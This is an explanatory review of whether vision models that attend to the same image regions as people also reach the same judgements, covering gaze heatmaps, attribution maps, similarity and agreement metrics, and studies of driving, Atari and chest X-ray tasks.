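# Does a model that looks where people look also judge as they do? Visual attention and agreement in safety-critical perception

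## What is compared, and how attention and judgement are measured

Visual attention is the selection of some parts of a scene for closer processing. In people, it shows in eye movements, which an eye tracker can record. Computer vision models also give some regions of an image more weight than others when producing an answer, and researchers can draw those weights as a map. They have compared these maps with maps of human gaze for road scenes, medical images and everyday photographs. They do this partly to learn how machine vision differs from human vision, and partly in the hope that a model that attends to what a competent person attends to will also reach that person's conclusions. Testing this hope requires measuring both attention and judgement on the same images, which few studies do.

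In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) showed thirty licensed drivers two-second dashcam clips and asked them to press one key if an accident was about to happen and another if not. They gave the same clips and question to several vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. In one illustrated case, the drivers answered correctly and the models did not. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.4 between the drivers' and the model's rankings of regions in the scene, so the regions that drew most of the drivers' attention tended to rank low for the model.

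Different regions and different verdicts make up only one of four possible outcomes. Take an imaginary clip in which a parked van may pull out:

| | Same verdict | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Similar regions | Driver and model both attend to the van, and both answer "accident" | Both attend to the van; the driver answers "accident", the model "no accident" |
| Different regions | The driver attends to the van and the model to the wet road; both answer "accident" | The driver attends to the van and answers "accident"; the model attends to the buildings and answers "no accident" |

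If attention similarity predicts agreement, driver and model should reach the same verdict on a larger share of the clips in the top row than in the bottom row. The number of clips in the top left cell is not enough to show this. Suppose attention is similar on 70 of 100 clips, and driver and model agree on 56 of those 70 and on 24 of the other 30. The top left cell then holds more than half of all the clips, but the rate of agreement is 80% in both rows, so attention similarity does not predict agreement.

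The table also omits accuracy, which is how often an answer matches what really happened. Judgement agreement is how often the driver and the model give the same answer, and they can agree when both are wrong. A study can report either measure without the other.

### From gaze to a heatmap

An eye tracker records where the eye is pointing many times a second, 120 times in Ryu and Wallraven's laboratory. The eye mostly rests briefly on one place, then jumps to another, and each rest is called a fixation. To make a heatmap, researchers mark the gaze points on a blank canvas the size of the image, blur each mark into a soft round spot, and add the spots together. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) follow the common practice of using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels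 on their display. One degree is roughly the size of the fovea, the small, sharp centre of vision, and the blur also allows for error in the tracker. Averaging the maps across viewers gives one human map per image.

A human attention map depends on how many people viewed the image and what task they were doing. Bylinskii and colleagues had 39 people per image. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, split 49 students into two groups and showed both the same 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The two groups' average maps for the same image correlated at only 0.66, so a comparison is cleanest when the model has the same task as the people.

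### Three kinds of model map

Some models compute attention weights as part of their ordinary working. Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models that divide an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. For every word it produces, the model gives each of the 196 patches a weight, and the weights sum to one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current vision-language models, the weight depends on how well a vector q for the current word matches a vector k for each patch:

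weight of patch i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Christian and colleagues averaged these weights over all the words of the caption and enlarged the result to 256 × 256 pixels. A transformer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and theirs had 32, each with its own map. They reported the head that best matched human fixations, and used cross-validation to make sure that the choice was stable. That guards against a lucky pick. It still gives the most human-like of 32 maps, which may not be the one that matters most for the caption.

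An attribution map comes from outside the ordinary working of the model. The researcher takes the score S that the model gives to an answer, say "accident", and asks how strongly each pixel x affects it. Ryu and Wallraven used the method called input times gradient, for which the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) gives the formula

A = (∂S/∂x) ⊙ x

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly, and ⊙ multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value. A linear model shows why the multiplication helps. If S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the derivative for pixel i is wᵢ, while the product wᵢxᵢ is what that pixel adds to the score. A pixel with a large weight and a value of zero therefore has high sensitivity but contributes nothing. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction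 between local attribution, the response to a tiny change, and global attribution, the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. Deep networks are not linear, so the product only approximates a pixel's contribution.

Both kinds of map require access to the model's internals, which companies do not provide for most commercial systems. Ryu and Wallraven could therefore score the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini but not their attention. Wang and Vallejo (2026) instead asked the model itself. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, they sent 33 scene photographs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it return 20 to 25 points per image, each with horizontal and vertical positions and a weight. They drew every point as a disc, blurred the discs, and compared the resulting map with the gaze of ten students.

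Wang and Vallejo's paper describes the model's output as a map of risk, but the prompt asks the model to predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing. It also tells the model to give priority to faces, vehicles and hazards and to favour the centre slightly, which gives the model part of the answer. The students were not checking for danger either, because they expected to be asked which pictures they liked best and least. Wang and Vallejo collected no judgements from the model or the students, so their study bears only on attention similarity.

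Researchers disagree about whether any of the three kinds of map shows what a model used for its answer. The scores below use the maps without testing this.

### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Call the model's map P and the human map Q, with values Pᵢ and Qᵢ at pixel i. The correlation coefficient, CC, is the ordinary Pearson correlation over all pixels:

CC = Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √[Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)² × Σ(Qᵢ − Q̄)²]

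The correlation between the model's attention map and the human one is 1 when the two maps rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. It drops equally whether the model's map misses a place where people looked or highlights a place where they did not.

Normalised scanpath saliency, NSS, uses only the N pixels on which people fixated. It is the model's average value there, counted in standard deviations s above the mean of its own map:

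NSS = (1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − P̄) / s, summed over fixated pixels

A score of 1 means that the map's values at fixated points are, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean. Chance is 0, and the score has no fixed upper limit.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, treats both maps as probability distributions that sum to one, and measures what is lost when P stands in for Q:

KL = Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

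A score of zero means the maps are identical, and higher scores mean a worse match. Because Pᵢ is in the denominator, the score can rise sharply if the model gives a near-zero value to even one region that people looked at. Researchers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the model's map detects fixations. The curve plots the share of fixated pixels above a threshold against the share of other pixels above it, for every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen unfixated one, so 0.5 is chance. Only the order of the values matters, and low values spread over the whole image barely lower the score.

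Bylinskii and colleagues scored some simple maps on 300 photographs, and these scores are reference points for interpreting the numbers. The last two rows show the results of Wang and Vallejo.

| Map compared with human gaze | CC | NSS | AUC | KL (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited other viewers (extrapolated) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0 |
| One other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
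| A blob in the middle of the image | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 2.75 |

The blob does well because photographers put their subject in the middle and viewers tend to look there anyway. Wang and Vallejo compared their models with an AUC of 0.5, which the blob easily exceeds. Their images were different, and they counted a much larger area as fixated, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-4o's lead over the blob looks small on NSS and AUC, and its KL score is worse than the blob's. Some of the apparent attention to hazards may therefore be attention to the middle of the picture.

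The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. Of the four models Wang and Vallejo tested, Gemini Pro ranked first on CC, NSS and AUC but last on KL. Anyone claiming that one model attends more like people than another therefore needs to name the measure.

Pixel scores suit smooth maps, but attribution maps tend to be sparse and speckled, so Ryu and Wallraven pooled attention over seven areas of interest: vehicles, people, flat surfaces such as the road, traffic lights and signs, buildings and other construction, vegetation, and sky. They summed the attention inside each area and divided it by the area's size. Dividing by size has a large effect on the ranking. For example, a traffic light that fills 1% of the frame and draws 5% of the attention ranks above a road surface that fills 40% and draws 40%.

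Kendall's tau then compares the model's ranking with the drivers'. Take every pair of areas and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Seven areas make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If 17 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and 4 are reversed, τ = (17 − 4)/21 = 0.62. The −0.4 in the opening case corresponds to about 15 reversed pairs out of 21, if all seven areas were in view. With so few areas, the measure is coarse. Two random rankings of seven areas give an average τ of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A τ of −0.4 on a single frame could therefore easily be chance, and only averages over many clips count as evidence.

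A similarity score should also be compared with a human ceiling, which is how closely people's maps match one another. Christian and colleagues used a rank correlation between the model's map and each person's map. On the task about other people's attention, their best model reached only 0.24, but two participants matched each other at only 0.27 on average, so the model reached 89% of the ceiling. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) computes the ceiling separately for each image, as the average correlation between pairs of viewers. This makes it possible to check whether a model comes close to people only on images where everybody looks at the same thing. Such a ceiling is more a reference point than a hard limit, because individual maps are noisy and a model map that resembles the group average can match each person better than people match one another.

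### Scoring the agreement of two sets of answers

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the model's answer equals the human answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, writes it as

B = (1/n) Σ 1[rᵢ = hᵢ]

where rᵢ is the model's response to item i, hᵢ the human response, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. When several people have answered, hᵢ is often the most common response, and then it helps to know how common it was. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) sorted images by how many of ten participants gave the same one of two answers. Even where all ten agreed, the four models under test matched them on only 45% to 55% of images, about what a coin would do. Disagreement among the people cannot explain a result like that.

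Because a coin already agrees half the time on a yes-or-no question, researchers usually subtract chance. Cohen's kappa does so for two observers:

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed share of matching answers. E is the share expected if each observer kept their own overall rate of each answer but answered independently of the other observer. If one says "accident" on a fraction a of the clips and the other on a fraction b, E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A correlation between the two sets of responses is a poor substitute, because a model whose estimated probability of an accident is always 0.3 below the human one correlates perfectly with people but still gives the opposite verdict on many clips.

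Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many observers. For each item, it uses the share of observer pairs who gave the same answer. If 24 of 30 drivers say "accident" and 6 do not, that share is (24 × 23 + 6 × 5) / (30 × 29) = 0.67. O is the average of these shares over all items, and E is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. Ryu and Wallraven found that Fleiss' kappa among their drivers was 0.13 for clips that ended 4.5 seconds before the event and 0.77 for clips that ended half a second before it. The drivers agreed so little on the early clips that there was almost no common verdict to compare a model with.

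They also computed the statistic among a model's own answers to six wordings of the question. In both uses it measures consistency within one side. For performance they report the macro F1 score, a measure related to accuracy that combines precision (how often an answer was correct when given) and recall (how often it was given when correct) for each of the two answers. So their study measures attention similarity between people and models, but for judgement it measures only consistency and accuracy. It does not report how often a model and the drivers gave the same verdict on the same clip.

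Two observers who are both accurate will agree a good deal simply because both track the truth. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to take that part out. They apply Cohen's kappa to whether each observer was right or wrong on each item, and leave aside which answer was given. With accuracies p and q, the overlap expected by chance is

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

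Suppose a person is right on 80% of 200 clips and a model on 70%. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the clips. Suppose they are actually both right on 125 clips and both wrong on 25, which is 75% of the total. Then κ = (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.34, and they share more errors than expected by chance at these accuracies.

On a two-way question, two observers who are both wrong have given the same answer, so the 75% is also their raw agreement. If each said "accident" on half of the clips, E is 50% and Cohen's kappa on the answers is 0.50, which is higher than 0.34. The same set of responses can therefore be defensibly reported as 75%, 0.50 or 0.34. With more than two options, two observers can both be wrong but give different answers, so the first figure need not equal their raw agreement.

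*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that unequal accuracies cap error consistency. In the worked case, the two could match on at most 90% of the clips, which puts the maximum at 0.74. It also notes that κ is zero if one observer is always right, whatever the other does. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the same point about models whose accuracy approaches 100%. A fall in error consistency as models improve may therefore not reflect any change in how they judge. When accuracies are equal, Klein and colleagues interpret κ as the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed match. They also found that the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 items, so the 0.34 from 200 clips is an imprecise estimate.

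For scale, Geirhos and colleagues measured 0.33 between pairs of people and 0.07 between people and a standard image classifier, on pictures of one object with the texture of another. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer models. High values indicate similar errors, which Geirhos and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since different procedures can produce identical outputs.

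### What "predicts" can mean

A claim that attention similarity predicts agreement can be about models, items or moments in time. In a comparison across models, each data point is one model's average similarity to human gaze and average agreement with human answers. Geirhos and colleagues made a plot like this for sixteen image classifiers, but used accuracy on a standard photograph test instead of similarity to human gaze. As accuracy increased, error consistency with people stayed the same for line drawings, rose for silhouettes and fell for ordinary photographs. Sixteen models is a reasonable number for such a plot. Christian and colleagues trained four, which is enough to compare designs but too few to establish a trend.

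In a comparison across items, each data point is one image or clip, and the model stays fixed. This comparison matters to anyone who wants to use an odd attention map as a warning that a particular verdict may be wrong. Ryu and Wallraven made such a comparison by dividing clips at the median of the model's accuracy and comparing tau between the upper and lower groups. However, they measured accuracy, which indicates agreement with the drivers only where the drivers were right. Easy items can also raise both similarity and agreement without any direct link between the two.

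A trend across models may not hold across the images that a single model judges. Christian and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fel and colleagues in which attribution maps became less like human attention as models became more accurate. Each of those models could still have been right on the images where its maps were most human-like.

The comparison over time uses successive moments of a single event as data points and tests whether model and driver come to agree as their attention converges. Ryu and Wallraven cut the six seconds that end half a second before each event into five two-second clips, each starting one second after the last. Neighbouring clips share a second of footage, so the five points are not independent. The drivers saw the clips in random order, as separate trials, so the series shows how attention and judgement vary with what is visible at each point before the crash. A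 driver who watched the whole approach could also have used what they saw in the earlier seconds.

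## Three answers to the question

Researchers disagree about whether similar attention predicts the same judgement. Some treat similar attention as evidence that two observers judge alike. Others argue that attention and judgement are separate enough for one to change without the other. A third group doubts that current attention maps can settle the question, because neither gaze nor a model's map reliably shows what an observer used to reach a judgement. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

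### Shared attention as evidence of shared judgement

Nobody can base a judgement on something they did not take in. If the only sign of danger in a clip is a parked van's front wheel turning towards the road, a driver who misses the wheel has no reason to expect the van to pull out. Two observers who both take in the wheel have the same evidence, so they should agree more often than two with different evidence.

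A related worry is that a model may reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose most accident clips in its training data happen to show rain. A model that relies on the wet road will often answer "accident" correctly, and will agree with drivers who were watching the van. On a dry day it will miss the van. Its attention map might reveal this problem in advance, though its earlier verdicts would not. Ryu and Wallraven worry that a model may base its decision on different evidence from an expert, and they see this uncertainty as an obstacle to deployment. They conclude that evaluation of safety-critical models should examine process as well as outcome, and that trust requires not only accurate predictions but also attention and reasoning "comparable to human experts".

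This recommendation holds even if attention similarity does not predict agreement on the test clips. In the rain example, the model and drivers agree while attending to different things, which is when the attention map is useful. If similar attention always went with the same verdict, the verdicts alone would be enough. The case for examining process is therefore about whether the model and drivers would agree under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

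The most developed experimental case comes from object recognition, in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022). The paper divides a visual strategy into where an observer finds the important features and how the observer uses them to decide. To measure the "where", Fel and colleagues used maps from two games in which players marked the parts of a photograph that they thought mattered for recognising the object. These maps record deliberate choices, not gaze. The researchers correlated them with attribution maps from 84 image classifiers. For the larger set of maps, they divided each correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

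The closest network reached 38% of this human ceiling. Among networks more accurate than that one, similarity fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network classified 85.8% of the photographs correctly but reached 22% of the ceiling, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues could not tell whether the best networks had become better than people at the task or were exploiting shortcuts in the photographs, like the rain in the example above. The trend also does not show whether the networks' answers became less human, because higher accuracy does not always bring closer agreement with people's judgements, as *More Accurate, Less Human* found with silhouettes.

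Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the players' maps while learning to classify. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

L = classification error + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Mᵢ)⁺ − z(Hᵢ)⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

Mᵢ and Hᵢ are the network's map and the players' map at the i-th level of detail. The function z rescales each map to mean zero and standard deviation one, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts, so the comparison concentrates on regions that are important in at least one map. The last term penalizes large network weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. A vision transformer trained this way rose from 29% to 73% of the human ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%.

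In the experiment on the "how", 199 people had 550 milliseconds to say whether a photograph contained an animal when only some of its most important pixels were visible. Accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. Although the harmonized transformer was trained without human decisions, its accuracy curve was closer to the human curve than an ordinary transformer's was. Aligning the "where" seems to have partly aligned the "how" too, as one would expect if shared attention leads to shared judgement.

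However, the curves are averages over many pictures. At a given level of masking, a network and a group of people can both be right on 70% of pictures but fail on different ones. The experiment compares how quickly their accuracy rises with more visual evidence, but does not measure whether their judgements agree on each picture. Fel and colleagues point out that two observers who consider the same regions important may still use them differently.

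### Why attention and verdict can come apart

After looking at the van, a driver still has to recognise that its wheel is turning, predict where it will go, and decide whether the risk is high enough to count as danger. Observers who attend to the same place can differ at any of these steps. People can fail to recognise a target even when they look directly at it, and Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026) describe these "looked-but-failed-to-see" errors in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*.

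Ryu, Ju and Wallraven (2025), in *Seeing What Matters*, report a "critical dissociation" between attention and performance. In a simulated drive towards a fork in the road, AI models predicted the driver's choice more accurately as the driver neared the fork, but the models' attention became less similar to people's. Human predictions also improved, and accurate observers tend to agree, so the models' judgements probably came to agree more with people's.

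The last step, the threshold for answering "accident", can separate two observers who are otherwise identical. Suppose a driver and a model have the same attention map on every clip and also make the same estimate p of the probability of an accident. Each answers "accident" when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging gives the threshold above which an observer answers "accident":

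t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The driver considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, so the driver's threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The model weights the two errors equally, so its threshold is 0.5. On the clip with the van, both estimate a 35% chance of an accident, so the driver answers "accident" and the model answers "no accident".

If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the clips, driver and model disagree on the 30% of clips where p falls between 0.2 and 0.5. The driver labels 80% of clips "accident" and the model labels 50%, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, and Cohen's kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Attention similarity is perfect on every clip, so it cannot predict which clips they disagree on. If all the clips came from the last second before a crash, most estimates would be near 1 and the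 disagreement would almost vanish, even though attention similarity would be the same.

Human drivers do seem to differ in their thresholds. In *Late detection of hazards in traffic*, Romero Medina (2016) reports that drivers who responded more slowly to hazards in one video test also answered "danger" less often in a second, and suggests that they may need more evidence before responding and are not necessarily worse at perceiving the risk. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, a study of 143 learner, novice, experienced and offender drivers, found that they also differed in d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes hazardous scenes from harmless ones regardless of their threshold.

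Someone who believes that shared attention leads to shared judgement could reply that researchers can easily remove a difference in thresholds by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. This resolves the disagreement in the example above, but it does not help if one observer fails to recognise the turning wheel, or recognises it and expects the van to wait.

Observers can also agree while attending to different things. One driver watches the van, another watches a cyclist swerve to avoid it, and both answer "accident". Road scenes often contain several signs of the same danger, such as brake lights or the reactions of other drivers, so observers can look at different signs and reach the same verdict for good reasons.

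### Doubts about the maps

The arguments so far assume that a map shows what an observer took in and used. Gaze shows where a person's eye pointed, but people can also notice something at the edge of vision or remember it from a moment earlier. For models, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) argue in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception* that measures which leave the image unchanged fail to isolate the features that cause the output. They removed objects from photographs with an image editor, then measured how much the descriptions written by people and by 19 vision-language models changed in meaning. An object counts as important if removing it changes the description a lot. This definition applies equally to people and models, and the method also works on commercial systems.

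A model's design can also affect its similarity score. Christian and colleagues trained their four captioning models on the same data and varied the decoder, the part that writes the caption. Models with an LSTM, an older design that processes words one at a time, reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, while those with a transformer decoder reached 47% to 74%. Yet the LSTM models' attention maps were diffuse and changed less between the two captioning tasks than people's gaze did. A broad map that covers where people usually look can score well without following the task closely. Ranking these models by attention similarity may therefore reflect how their decoders spread attention more than which evidence determined their captions.

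### One study, read three ways

A study of game-playing programs from 2020 shows how the three positions can interpret the same data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared expert human players with agents that had learned six Atari video games by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with points as the reward. They trained five copies of an agent for each game with a popular algorithm called PPO. To map an agent's attention, they blurred the screen around one point at a time and calculated

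S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I blurred at i, j)‖²

Here π(I) is the set of values that the network computes from the screen image I and uses to choose its next move. A point scores highly if blurring it changes those values a lot. This is a more direct test than a gradient because it alters the image and measures the effect.

The human gaze maps were also generated by a model. Agents make mistakes that experts rarely make, so they reach screens for which there is no human gaze data. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network on expert players' gaze and used it to predict where an expert would look on the agents' screens. On expert play not used in training, the predicted maps correlated with real gaze at 0.56.

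On 100 ordinary frames per game, the average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. Across ten stages of training, this similarity correlated with the game score at 0.81 on average. Two quantities that both increase with training will correlate even if neither affects the other, but similarity to a map of simple motion on the screen correlated with the score at only 0.40. Among agents trained with different algorithms, those with more human-like attention also tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games.

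Guo and colleagues then collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, leaving out one game that the agent played almost perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders and enemies, attention similarity was significantly lower on these frames than on ordinary ones. In one example, the agent failed to attend to an enemy that the human attention map highlighted. They call this "bad perception". In Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, similarity was higher on the failure frames. The agent attended to the approaching ghost, as a person would, but ran into it. They call this "bad policy", meaning that the agent chose the wrong move despite having the right information.

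Montezuma's Revenge and the correlations with game score fit the view that shared attention produces shared judgement. Ms. Pac-Man fits the view that the two are separate, because the agent attended to the danger and still made the wrong move. The results for Ms. Pac-Man also differ depending on whether the comparison is across models or across items. Over the course of training, the agent's score correlated with its attention similarity at 0.91. On individual frames, however, similarity was higher just before the agent lost a life, so low similarity would have been a misleading warning sign. This may be because a nearby ghost draws everyone's attention, whatever they do next.

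Someone who doubts the maps would say that the label "bad policy" assumes too much. A high score on the ghost shows only that blurring the ghost changes the network's values, not that the network treats the ghost as a threat. An agent that mistook the ghost for something worth eating could produce the same map, and its mistake would be one of perception rather than policy. The model of human gaze has a similar weakness. It was trained on expert play, which contains few desperate situations, so its predictions are least certain on the failure frames.

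An experiment on another Atari game supports this doubt about the agents' maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied Amidar, where the player must cover a maze while avoiding enemies. Their agent's maps often highlighted the on-screen score. They changed this score in four ways, for example by holding it constant or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's play worsened by different amounts, but the strength of highlighting over time stayed close to the original. Changes in highlighting and in reward correlated at only 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that such maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the game itself. Guo and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the same kind of test.

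A later Atari study, *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a network that learned from human play and predicted the players' actions accurately even with parts of the image masked. The regions it relied on resembled a map of predicted gaze, which suggests that gaze is related to what guides players' actions. But the resemblance holds for general patterns of play, not for exact moments.

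Guo and colleagues measured attention similarity and game performance. They did not measure judgement agreement directly, because no human chose a move on the failure frames. Losing a life is a reasonable sign that an agent did something an expert would have avoided, but an expert might also have been trapped on some of those frames.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Similar attention maps are neither sufficient nor necessary for agreement. The driver and model with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 have similar maps but give different verdicts, and the drivers who watch the van and the cyclist agree even though their maps differ.

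Similar attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement, but the two can still be linked, and the strength of the link should depend on the scene. Suppose a turning wheel is the only sign of danger. Suppose also that the driver and the model agree on 90% of clips when both notice the wheel, but on only 50% when one misses it and has to guess. Attention similarity would then be a strong predictor of agreement, with a difference of 40 percentage points between the two cases.

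If the scene also includes the cyclist, who is just as informative as the wheel, an observer who misses the wheel notices the cyclist 80% of the time. Agreement without shared attention then rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so the difference shrinks to 8 points. Neither observer has become better or worse at judging, but the cyclist provides other evidence for the same verdict. The link between shared attention and agreement could therefore be strong in a task where one small region contains all the evidence, and almost absent on a busy street.

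Imperfect maps weaken the link further. Suppose half of the clips truly involve shared attention, and the maps put 30% of each half in the wrong group. The observed difference would then be 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one, so 40 points would shrink to 16 and 8 points to about 3. With accurate maps, a few dozen clips would give an 80% chance of detecting the 40-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 3-point difference would take about 3,700 independent clips. Ryu and Wallraven used 500 clips with overlapping footage, cut from 100 videos. A driving study of that size could easily find no link, whether because none exists, because the scenes allow several ways to reach the same verdict, or because the maps are poor.

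## Whether attention maps show what was used

Suppose a model is given a clip in which a van pulls out and a cyclist swerves to avoid it, and it puts the probability of an accident at 95%. The probability falls to 90% if a researcher hides only the van or only the cyclist, but to 10% if both are hidden. Hiding one at a time suggests that neither matters much, while showing the van without the cyclist suggests that the van is nearly enough to produce the original prediction. The first method tests whether an object is necessary given the rest of the scene, and the second tests whether it is sufficient. The two methods produce heatmaps that can score differently against the same human gaze.

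### Why one model has several maps

An attention weight measures how much of a patch's content one head copies at one step. A large weight adds little if the patch's content vector is small, and later layers may not use what the head copied. The patches have also exchanged information before the model begins its answer, so a patch over the sky may by then carry information about a van elsewhere in the image.

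Gradients measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in the image, such as making a van slightly darker. Because the van is still recognizable after such a change, a gradient-based attribution map can be faint on the van even if removing the van would change the model's verdict.

Coordinates that a model gives on request, like those in Wang and Vallejo's study, are themselves answers from the model. They show what it used only if it can report where its information came from. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler ability. They made only part of an image available and asked the model which part it was. Existing vision-language models failed to locate that part, although training on the task helped.

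*AnswerMap* (2026) compares several maps from one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The paper's own method divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether a given object is there. A cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column, so the map measures sufficiency, or how far part of the image is enough on its own for the model to answer "yes". The paper tests each map in two ways. The first test checks whether the map is high at the point the model gives when asked to locate the object. The second greys out the eight cells, out of 64, where the map is highest and counts how often a correct answer changes.

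| Map | AUC at the model's own point | Changed answers, questions about text in images | Changed answers, questions about scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention weights, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The attention weights did worse than chance at finding where the model pointed. On the scene questions, deleting the most attended cells did no more damage than deleting random ones. AnswerMap's lead in the pointing test is less impressive than it looks, because both the strips and the pointing test involve asking the model where an object is. The deletion test is a more direct measure of what the model used, and on that test the old method of hiding one cell at a time came within five percentage points of AnswerMap.

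A bias towards the edges of the image may explain the below-chance score. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, found this bias consistently in vision-language models, whereas people's gaze tends towards the centre. They also trained a model to align its attention with the regions named in its reasoning. Attention to those regions rose when they controlled for the wording. But the model adapted mainly by changing its text, writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions, so a closer match between a model's words and its attention can come from vaguer wording.

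### Sanity checks on attribution maps

The best-known tests of attribution maps predate these models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned must change when that learning is removed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

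Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. It hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

Input times gradient, the method Ryu and Wallraven used on dashcam clips, gave a split result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, and the strength of the map stayed correlated with the original. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. A linear model shows why. Let each weight wᵢ be a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then

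average of |wᵢxᵢ| = σ√(2/π) × |xᵢ|, and average of wᵢxᵢ = 0

If the signs of its values are ignored, an untrained model's attention map is on average a copy of the image. Such a map can resemble human gaze wherever people look at parts of the image with strong pixel values. Pooling the map over vehicles, road and sky blurs the outlines, but a region with stronger pixel values still has higher map values.

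Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both passed. When an image shows a single object on an empty background, a map has nothing else to highlight, so trained and untrained networks can produce similar maps even if the method is sound. Passing is also limited evidence, since a map can change with the weights and still miss what caused a particular answer.

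### Tests on current vision-language models

The closest test in a safety-critical setting uses chest X-rays. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models whether a finding was present, covered the image one patch at a time, and measured how much this shifted the answer. The correlations between these shifts and the attention weights were −0.10, −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and −0.12 for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Patches with more attention therefore tended to affect the answer slightly less.

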